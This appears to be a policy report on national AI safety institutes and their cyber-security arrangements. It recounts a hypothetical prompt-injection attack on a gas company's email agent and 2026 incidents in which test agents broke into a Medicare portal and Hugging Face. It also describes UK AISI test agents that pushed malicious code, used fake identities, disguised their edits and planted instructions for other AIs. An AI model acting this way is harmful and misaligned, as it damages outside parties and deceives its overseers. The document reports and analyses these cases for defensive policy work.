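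| Defence ministry | Member of the council | Passes warnings to defence companies |
| Four research institutes | Joint research and advice | None in the reporting chain |

The council can't supervise much detail. Its first meeting, in February 2024, lasted 35 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). The third, 13 months later, lasted an hour. But the attendees were senior. Sanae Takaichi, then science minister and later prime minister, gave the opening speech at the first meeting. The police sent the head of their cyber bureau to both meetings, so J-AISI's director had at least met the officials who would deal with a serious attack.

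Attack reports take a different route. An infrastructure company that discovers an intrusion, or signs of one, reports it to the ministry responsible for its sector, which passes the report to the National Cybersecurity Office. The office combines reports from different sectors and sends warnings back through the ministries. It also encourages companies to consult the police.

Since 1 October 2026, the government has had the power to access and disable the computers behind an attack, under what it calls active cyber defence. Latif (2026), in *Japan mulls over utilizing cutting-edge AI systems to counter cyberattacks*, reports that Yoichi Iida, the national cyber director, thought it "inevitable" that Japan would use advanced AI in its cyber defence. He wanted to automate more of the work but leave the final decisions to people.

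### Guides for companies that test their own systems

Until 2026 J-AISI concentrated on helping companies test their own systems, whereas UK AISI tests models built by others. J-AISI published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover on 18 September 2024, and a guide to red teaming a week later. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISIの今年度の取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2025) includes repairing the weaknesses found as part of red teaming. This makes sense for a guide aimed at the company that owns the system, since an outside tester can usually only report what it found.

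In March 2025 J-AISI added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide, along with reports from a trial on a prototype AI system. Six months later it released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data, because many companies lacked the specialist knowledge to turn the guides into tests. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

J-AISI's security team surveys research and coordinates with its foreign counterparts. In March 2025 J-AISI published a paper that collects known attacks on AI systems from the academic literature, partly so that testers could use it alongside the red-teaming guide. J-AISI has held four meetings on AI security with outside experts, and 11 IT industry groups have attended since the second meeting.

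The communications ministry used the paper on known attacks as reference material for its own panel on AI security. In March 2026 the ministry published a separate guideline, which @IT's *LLMを「危ないプロンプト」から守る“総務省お墨付き”の具体策とは？* (2026) describes. The guideline concentrates on prompt injection and on attacks that overload a system with demanding requests. It leaves out AI agents because the threats to them were changing too fast for the ministry to give stable advice. Five weeks later, the Five Eyes agencies published guidance on agents. Japan didn't sign it, and the March guideline was still the Japanese government's newest document on AI security.

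### An incident at a gas company

J-AISI's work on incidents covers agents. In January 2026 it published a book on the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which is a framework rather than software. In *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026) presents the framework as an addition to NIST's standard guide to incident response. He argues that tests before release can't fully predict how an AI system will behave, because its behaviour also depends on the users, data and tools it works with. He concludes that organisations should also test whether they could cope with an incident.

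Nimura judges this readiness by two properties, observability and controllability. Observability means staff can see what goes into and comes out of each part of the system, so they can quickly tell where something has gone wrong. Controllability means they can stop just the affected part while people take over its work. Observability helps with the detection and analysis stages of ordinary incident response, and controllability helps with containment, removal of the cause, and recovery.

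Suppose a gas company has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, books engineers and sends replies. A criminal sends a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent starts to include other customers' addresses in its replies to him.

The company's preparations determine how well it can respond. An ordinary response plan would list its servers, its user accounts and the people to phone. For the agent, the company also needs a list of the model, data sources and tools the agent uses, and who supplies each one. It has to log the traffic between these parts and make sure clerks can still answer emails by hand.

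The company's ordinary security software finds no malware and no suspicious login, because the agent is using its own valid account. But a check on the agent's outgoing emails flags a reply that contains nine addresses. Investigators trace the logs backwards from that reply, rather than looking for a stolen password or an unpatched program as they would in an ordinary intrusion. They find that the model requested the addresses from the accounts database just after it read the criminal's email. They can now search the inbox for similar messages.

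Next the company has to contain the attack. Disconnecting the whole system would stop customers with broken boilers from booking an engineer, so the company instead removes the agent's ability to send email and has clerks write the replies. The agent can still prepare bookings, but a careful company would have a clerk approve them, since another hostile email could produce false ones.

After an ordinary intrusion, the company would remove the cause by deleting the malware and installing a patch. Here it can delete the email and any notes the agent saved from it, but the model will still sometimes follow instructions in the text it reads. Nimura's slides say that prompt injection gets past an agent's defences 1% to 33% of the time. The company therefore changes the agent's permissions so that it can open only the account of the customer who wrote the email. The same attack may still work on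 the model, but it will no longer expose anyone else's address.

The company recreates the incident before it reconnects the agent's email. Nimura thinks repeating the pre-release tests is not enough, and recommends rebuilding incidents from what happened. The company resends the hostile email many times in different wordings, because the model may respond differently each time. It also checks how long its staff take to notice and stop the agent. Staff should be able to explain their decisions afterwards, which Nimura counts as part of readiness.

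Other companies may use the same model and have the same weakness. Nimura proposes a common format for listing the parts of an AI system, agreed procedures for responding, and an early warning network. In May 2026 these were still proposals. The gas company would report the attack to its ministry and, through it, to the National Cybersecurity Office, but J-AISI has no formal role in that process. J-AISI might hear about the case only through its contacts, although it plans to collect information on AI incidents and share it with other agencies.

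Stopping only the affected part also requires a system whose parts can work separately. If the gas company used one model to read emails, make bookings and write replies, and that model was faulty, clerks would have to take over all three tasks. For a small company, this may be a reason not to replace the clerks.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Japan's government dealt with the banks first. Masaaki Taira, a former minister for cyber security, said that news of talks between American officials, Anthropic and financial institutions in mid-April prompted the ruling party to draft an emergency proposal. He expected the National Cybersecurity Office and J-AISI to support the Financial Services Agency, according to Adnkronos' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*. The agency's working group first met on 14 May. Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026)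 lists the central bank, the stock exchange group, the three largest banks and Anthropic's Japan office among the attendees.

On 18 May the government adopted a wider package called Project YATA-Shield. The name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and refers to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition, because the project is meant to show the threat accurately. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* reproduces the National Cybersecurity Office's summary, which lists nine measures. Five concern finding and fixing software flaws, including by working more closely with foreign governments and large technology companies. The other four concern infrastructure operators and government bodies, and include extending the financial sector's early work to other sectors.

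One of the nine measures is technical support from J-AISI. According to @IT's *Claude Mythosの登場に危機感 政府が新防衛構想「Project YATA-Shield」を始動* (2026), J-AISI was to evaluate how good frontier models are at hacking and how easily criminals could misuse them, then draw up guidelines and share its findings. It would also develop test methods and work with foreign institutes, including UK AISI.

The same day, nine government bodies, not including J-AISI, issued a joint warning to infrastructure operators, the National Cybersecurity Office's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). It cites UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview as evidence that basic protections still matter, and repeats CISA's advice to prepare to run essential services while cut off from outside networks. It also refers operators to management guidelines and training from the IPA, which hosts J-AISI. The warning does not mention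 J-AISI, probably because J-AISI had no test of Mythos Preview to contribute.

Much of the advice resembles what British ministers sent to companies in April. The Japanese bodies also asked operators to decide in advance how they would choose between installing an urgent fix and keeping a service running. Takashi Kadomatsu, a senior official at the National Cybersecurity Office, said in a July speech that a company can't restart the system that runs its main business whenever a fix arrives, so its managers have to judge which systems to update and when. They will have to make this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

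Takahiro Anno, who leads the opposition party Team Mirai, complained in May that the government had taken time to act, and compared it with Britain. The Japanese warning came 33 days after the British ministers' letter. @IT's *攻撃元に政府が「アクセス・無害化」 AI時代に変わる日本のサイバー安全保障* reports that Kadomatsu replied, in effect, that officials had worked through the spring holidays and produced one of the world's first policy packages on frontier AI. Both have a point, since a letter is much quicker to write than a plan that a dozen ministries have to carry out.

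In June Japan gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, called this "a major step forward", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to fix software, but the government did not say whether any company outside finance could use the model.

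### Plans to strengthen J-AISI

Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, under a law passed earlier that year to promote AI. The plan called for J-AISI to grow immediately to about twice its size and to carry out technical evaluations of AI models. J-AISI reported a staff of about 30 in March 2026, and doubling that number would bring it level with the US institute.

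The cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026, after only seven months. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* attributes the change to the rapid development of AI, including Mythos. The revised plan calls for constantly strengthening measures against cyber attacks.

On 31 July the government's cyber security headquarters, led by the prime minister, repeated the call for a fundamentally stronger J-AISI in its annual plan. Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026), in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*, also describe a new common standard for 16 infrastructure sectors. Protection had varied between sectors, and the government had never named the companies that its plans covered. Ministries will now name them and write the common requirements into each sector's safety standards. These requirements include measures against attacks that AI makes faster and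 larger. Shimizu and Ishikawa expected the standard to take effect in October.

When the standard came out in the autumn, Japan had already recorded more than 500 cyber attacks that year, according to a count by the Yomiuri newspaper and the security company Trend Micro cited in DT Next's *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*. One attack on a car-sharing service had exposed data from 6.6 million accounts. On 6 November, the government announced an emergency package, which *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts at $63 million. The package includes a team that will use AI to look for weaknesses in computer systems.

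### From writing guides to testing a model

By December J-AISI had completed at least part of its task under Project YATA-Shield. On 30 October it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because twice a low score may still be low. J-AISI had said in March that it would start building an environment for evaluating models, so publishing a result seven months later was quick for a small institute. It is unclear whether J-AISI had also finished the guidelines by then.

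J-AISI could test GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission because Z.ai had published the weights. Its access to closed models is less certain. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but five months later it wrote that Japan still needed to explore working with companies on safety assessments, as the British and American institutes already did. In autumn 2026 the government was still asking Anthropic and OpenAI for wider access to their models, and it wanted to hear about serious software flaws before they became public, according to a Nikkei report in CNA's *Japan to seek software vulnerability data from US AI firms*.

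The IPA could help with the second request, since it already receives flaw reports in confidence and has an established way to contact software makers. This is the best practical argument for putting J-AISI in the IPA. If J-AISI finds that a model can exploit a flaw in a common program, its staff can report it to colleagues who handle such flaws every day. The staff can also reach companies through the IPA's courses and guidelines, which infrastructure operators already use.

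These short lines of communication don't extend to the rest of the government. In its annual report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many partners have different rules for handling information. It says that its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly, and that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit. Project YATA-Shield shows that many Japanese ministries can agree on a plan within weeks when the National Cybersecurity Office, which exists to coordinate them, leads the work. J-AISI has to satisfy a similar number of ministries, but it has about 30 people and no power over any ministry.

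J-AISI's independence is harder to judge. The IPA answers to the economy ministry, which promotes Japanese industry, and J-AISI's aims include encouraging innovation in the use of AI. No public evidence shows that anyone has interfered with its findings. But an unfavourable report on a Chinese model is unlikely to upset a Japanese ministry. The GLM-5.3 evaluation therefore gives little idea of what would happen if J-AISI found a serious weakness in a Japanese company's model.

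## France, Singapore and Australia: three other arrangements

Japan put its institute inside a body that already handled software flaws. France made its institute out of four existing bodies, including the national cyber security agency. Singapore's institute is at a university, and Australia's is in the industry department. Of France, Singapore and Australia, only Australia has had a publicly known break-in by an AI agent at a government website. Its cyber security agency heard about the break-in several days before its AI institute did.

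### France: four members and two supervisors

The French government launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), its mission is to bring together the main national bodies that already specialised in the field. LNE (2025) names four members: LNE itself, the national testing laboratory; ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, a public research institute for computer science; and PEReN, a centre in the economy ministry that gives regulators technical help with digital services.

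Two government offices direct INESIA: the SGDSN (the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security) and the DGE (the economy ministry's directorate for business). The SGDSN is also ANSSI's parent body, and ANSSI itself is part of INESIA. This formal tie is closer than the British one, since the NCSC works with UK AISI but isn't part of it.

INESIA has no legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two people involved in French AI policy and research. A body without legal personality can't normally hire people or sign contracts in its own name, so a company that wanted to share an unreleased model with INESIA would presumably have to sign with one of its members. According to the interview, Inria had worked with the other three members on these subjects for over a year before the launch and had had agreements with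 each of them for several years, so the launch mainly gave existing partners a name and a common direction.

INESIA's members would probably divide a test according to their skills. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, covering language, images and robotics. It could decide how many attempts a hacking test needs and what counts as a pass. ANSSI describes itself as the national authority on cyber issues linked to AI, so it could judge whether an attack that worked in the test would also work on a French ministry. Inria's researchers could study why a safeguard failed. Unlike a new institute, INESIA does not have to recruit these specialists, but they all have other jobs, and no member can order another to put INESIA's work first.

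ANSSI's best-known contribution at the time of the launch was an exercise it ran itself. It brought public and private organisations together at Campus Cyber, a cyber security centre in Paris, to work through an attack on AI systems, using eleven questions to guide the discussion (ANSSI, 2025). One aim was to get AI and cyber security specialists to cooperate more, which is also the purpose of including ANSSI in INESIA.

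Joint publications by ANSSI and INESIA are harder to find. ANSSI's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the agency's own guidance on generative AI systems and on managing AI's cyber risks. It also lists work that ANSSI led with foreign partners, including design principles for systems built on language models (2025) and a text on inventories of the parts in an AI system (2026). ANSSI doesn't present any of these as joint work with INESIA. It may still contribute to INESIA's evaluations, but the page would not necessarily list those contributions.

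The French arrangement may soon get more complicated. At a hearing of the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker said that the prime minister had announced on 30 April 2026 a national authority for digital technology and AI. The authority was one of several measures against cyber threats to the state's systems, an area ANSSI also covers.

### Singapore: a university institute and a government agency

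Singapore's AI Safety Institute is at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), a government agency, writes the country's guidance on securing AI systems.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its Guidelines and a Companion Guide in 2024. CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* acknowledges several foreign models for them, including the NCSC and CISA guidelines that CSA had signed the year before. The Guidelines set out principles, and the Companion Guide offers practical measures that organisations can choose from. CRN Asia's *Singapore unveils guidelines to secure AI systems* lists five stages in a system's life, from planning and design to end of life. The British government added the end-of-life stage to its own code a few months later.

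The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) was also early to issue guidance on AI agents. Its *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025) announced a draft addendum on 22 October 2025, six months before the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on agents, and asked for comments by the end of December. The final version, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), appeared on 17 June, about seven weeks after the Five Eyes guidance. The addendum is voluntary.

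The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that CSA developed it with "industry, government, and international partners". The AI Safety Institute may have been one of them, but there is no obvious sign that the institute and CSA have published anything jointly or made a formal agreement.

The clearest connection is Josephine Teo, who is minister for both digital development and cyber security. Her digital ministry oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which works with the institute. Holding both jobs means she can settle disputes over who should deal with a new model, but she won't review test results every week, so staff at the institute and CSA would need a routine way to exchange findings.

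TechNode Global reports that IMDA and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to research agents and develop tests for AI models, including tests in several languages. IMDA, the institute and Microsoft will also work with other government agencies to explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models. If CSA is one of those agencies, it could learn what a new model can do from the people testing it, rather than depending on someone to pass the results on.

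### Australia: a new institute and an established intelligence agency

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. When the government announced it in November 2025, much of it did not yet exist. In an internal briefing released later (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), officials listed recruitment and computing power for tests among the priorities. Parts of the institute's monitoring and international work were already in place.

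The institute had begun testing models by July 2026, according to a Shepparton News report of a speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister. Its first publication, a report released in August, covers what can happen when an organisation's AI agents interact with those of customers, suppliers or strangers. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) says the department commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

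Australia's institute began without powers over companies. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives it the tasks of monitoring and testing AI, sharing what it learns and advising regulators, who keep their existing responsibilities. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security. The chapter mentions the intelligence agencies only as a group and sets out no formal link between the institute and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

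ASD is a signals intelligence agency, like GCHQ and the NSA, and contains the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which led the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. In the same month, the Australian Government (2026) warned its departments that frontier AI was creating a "vulnerability storm". It issued the warning under a security framework that Home Affairs oversees, and ASD wrote an annex. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the annex said that attackers now needed hours rather than days to exploit a flaw, so organisations should put basic security measures in place and isolate or replace old systems.

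ASD also responds quickly to news. On 24 July it issued a notice about OpenAI models that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that month (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). On 10 August ABC News reported that somebody's AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day ASD used the story to illustrate the behaviour risks in its guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

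ASD could publish so fast partly because it had already written the advice and had nothing to test. The institute and ASD don't appear to have published anything together as of early December 2026.

### What the agreement with Britain covers

The Australian institute does have a formal partnership with UK AISI, under a memorandum of understanding that Narayan and Charlton signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The institutes will follow developments in frontier AI, including its possible uses in cyber attack and defence. They will share research findings and information on what models can do, and work on good practice in testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that staff may move temporarily between the institutes. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* quotes Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, as saying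 the agreement would help the two to "identify risks early".

The British announcement doesn't mention the NCSC or ASD, or what either institute should do during an attack. These omissions are understandable, because the two agencies already work together through the Five Eyes. For a new institute, the main benefit is probably access to a larger team's methods and results. That benefit depends partly on UK AISI keeping its access to American models, which was in doubt by September.

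### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics.

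Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page for requesting reports. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

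Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it weeks later while searching through billions of past test and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The table uses Australian dates, which are sometimes a day later than those in foreign reports.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
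| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and Services Australia tells ASD | 88 |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office know | 92 |
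| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date on which ASD heard. The institute found out roughly four days later, as did the coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents.

OpenAI had written to a mailbox that the public can use to report software flaws, and Services Australia treated the message as a flaw report. Its staff checked the mailbox once a day and began checking whether the flaw was real after the weekend. But OpenAI's model had already used the flaw, so OpenAI was also reporting an intrusion, which calls for a much faster response. Under NIST's distinction between sharing information and reporting an incident, OpenAI sent an incident report to a mailbox meant for flaw reports.

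ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Finding one bad run among billions understandably takes time. The next four weeks are harder to defend, because Services Australia confirmed in September that the flaw was still there, and anyone else who discovered it could have got in without a password. A short warning in August, with details to follow, would have let the agency fix the flaw about a month earlier.

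### Who investigated

ASD helped with the forensic investigation, which had to establish what the agent had done and whether it had reached other government systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese saw no evidence of a wider compromise. He also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

The agent may have visited three other sites, run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and by state agencies in New South Wales and Victoria. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that this activity appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents released in November cast doubt on that description for the first of these sites, where the agent had tried to get data that wasn't public.

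The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a separate review of how the government had coped, with the coordinator, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered subjects including what AI companies should have to report, who in government should be told, and whether existing criminal offences were adequate. The review is the institute's clearest role in the case. There is no public sign that it helped in the first response, when it might have asked OpenAI how the agent was set up or whether the public version of the model could do the same thing.

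The police played a smaller role. Ministers had raised the possibility of a criminal offence, but Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government acted sooner on the old website than on the law. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked the agency to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that, within a week of the announcement, the government had also ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems.

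### A larger job for the institute

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported a plan to require AI companies to tell the government immediately when their models went rogue. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no start date and only call for officials to consider reporting requirements. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

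Under the plan, the institute would assess the safety of AI models, while a new regulator could penalise companies that refused independent checks or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would give the Australian institute a regulator to call on, which the British, American and Japanese institutes lack.

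Legal backing might not be enough, because an American developer could delay a model's launch in Australia instead of handing it over early, and the White House might support the developer. The institute would also need people who can test the strongest models. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people?" The question is fair, because the institute had started testing only months earlier and an outside organisation had written its first report.

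### Speed, independence and threat intelligence

Of the three countries, only Australia offers evidence of how fast its arrangement works in a real case. If Services Australia had alerted the institute as soon as its staff read OpenAI's email, the institute would have known about eight days earlier. That would have been useful, but OpenAI had already taken 83 days, so a reporting duty for companies would probably save more time than any reorganisation in Canberra. France's exercise and Singapore's eight months of work on its addendum don't show how either country would handle an attack.

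Being outside the government helps Singapore's institute stay independent, although it may need IMDA's help to get access to frontier models. Australia's institute is part of a department that promotes industry, and J-AISI's host answers to a department with the same role. INESIA is under two government offices, but members such as Inria can publish research under their own names. These arrangements don't show how an institute would behave if its findings embarrassed ministers. The Medicare review might have helped answer that, but the government hasn't released the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

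France has the best formal route for threat intelligence, because ANSSI is a member of INESIA and handles attacks on French organisations. But ANSSI is not an intelligence service, so it depends on others for secrets collected abroad, while ASD collects them itself. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, and that its annual report listed the unintended actions of AI agents among the new threats.

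It is unclear how much of this reaches the Australian institute. ASD knew about the Medicare break-in four days before the institute did, but it may have been waiting for the facts. The institute could also learn about threats indirectly from UK AISI, which designs its tests with the NCSC. In Singapore, university researchers would probably need security clearances before CSA could show them anything secret.

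## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during an internal test. It was one of many agents that attacked real systems during testing or training in 2026, and a test at UK AISI led to a similar attack in July. When an institute's own test leads to an attack, the institute has the best information about it but also has to explain its own mistakes.

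### Break-ins that began in company tests

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

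OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company noticed nothing for a week, until well after the threat was over. Hugging Face therefore seems to have dealt with the most urgent part of the attack without OpenAI's logs.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. An investigator used to criminals and spies might not have thought of that motive.

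Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also had agents that left their test environments and hacked real organisations over the summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The main cases, apart from Medicare, were these:

| Developer | Organisations broken into | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
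| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Anthropic | Three, with a fourth incident later | 30 July and September |
| Meta | One | By 8 August |
| Google | Three | By mid-October |

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first three cases came from misconfigured tests going back to April, and Reuters reported the fourth. The figures for Google and Meta come from press reports that Johnson links to.

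The table includes only cases that somebody noticed. Johnson writes that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody can check that guess, because the monitoring was often too weak to record what the agents did.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by companies showing off the power of their new tools. The Hugging Face case is hard to reconcile with that suspicion, because the victim announced it before OpenAI knew about it. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, then reported an incident of its own.

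### UK AISI's own incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

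| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 strayed in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

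In the most serious sequence of actions, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also contacted people directly to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow.

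None of the most serious attempts succeeded. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. A more capable agent might have been more convincing.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. They therefore had no need to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, and they did not do so or attack the institute's other systems. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, as is usual in such tests.

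The institute had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

Mistakes in the set-up made the problem worse in some runs, where the task description wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. An agent that keeps trying will then look for one outside them. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task within the rules.

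The institute could not be certain whether the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as characters in a simulation. The maintainer faced the same attack either way, but the remedy depends on what the agents believed. Clearer instructions might be enough if an agent mistook real people for part of the exercise, but if it believed they were real and carried on, the institute would have to rely on barriers that work whatever the agent does.

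### From the alert to the new controls

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The test team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code submission. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, about three days before the institute noticed it.

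Later on 28 July the institute cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed authorities including the NCSC, according to Out-Law, which read the institute's technical report. Before going public, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. The institute also contacted others who were affected.

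The incident report was public by 5 August, eight days after the alert, when Willison (2026) linked to it on his technology blog and wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". OpenAI took much longer to warn about the Medicare break-in, but the institute had an easier job because its incident was only days old when it was discovered.

The institute then promised to stop giving agents internet access by default, so teams that want it must justify it. It was building controls over which parts of the network an agent can reach in cyber ranges, as it already had for its other evaluations. It was also introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and extra checks that each task has a proper solution. Staff were reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

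By 28 September, UK AISI was studying the problem more safely, in simulations where agents had no real maintainers to deceive. According to AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a simulation may not be realistic enough to show how an agent would treat real people.

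### What the NCSC did

The NCSC knew about the incident from the first day, but there is no public evidence that it led the response or investigated. UK AISI's own security team raised the alarm, and its staff ended the tests and read through the runs. The incident report mentions the NCSC only to recommend its guidance and Early Warning service to other organisations. The agency's clearest contribution came afterwards, when it supported the security changes that let most of the testing resume.

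This division was reasonable on the day because the institute could stop its own machines faster than anyone else and knew what the agents were supposed to be doing. The NCSC would have been more useful if the malicious code had got into the project, because it could then have warned organisations that used the software.

In August the NCSC published a statement by Ollie Whitehouse on the recent incidents in frontier AI evaluations. He called for strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight, and clear plans for dealing with the unexpected. He added, "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

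Whitehouse didn't name any organisation, but his criticism applied to UK AISI, the NCSC's closest partner, as much as to the companies. UK AISI had said that its monitoring detected the traffic after the fact. The two bodies agreed on the remedy, so the statement caused no visible dispute. But it suggests that the NCSC was willing to criticise the institute's methods in public, if only in general terms.

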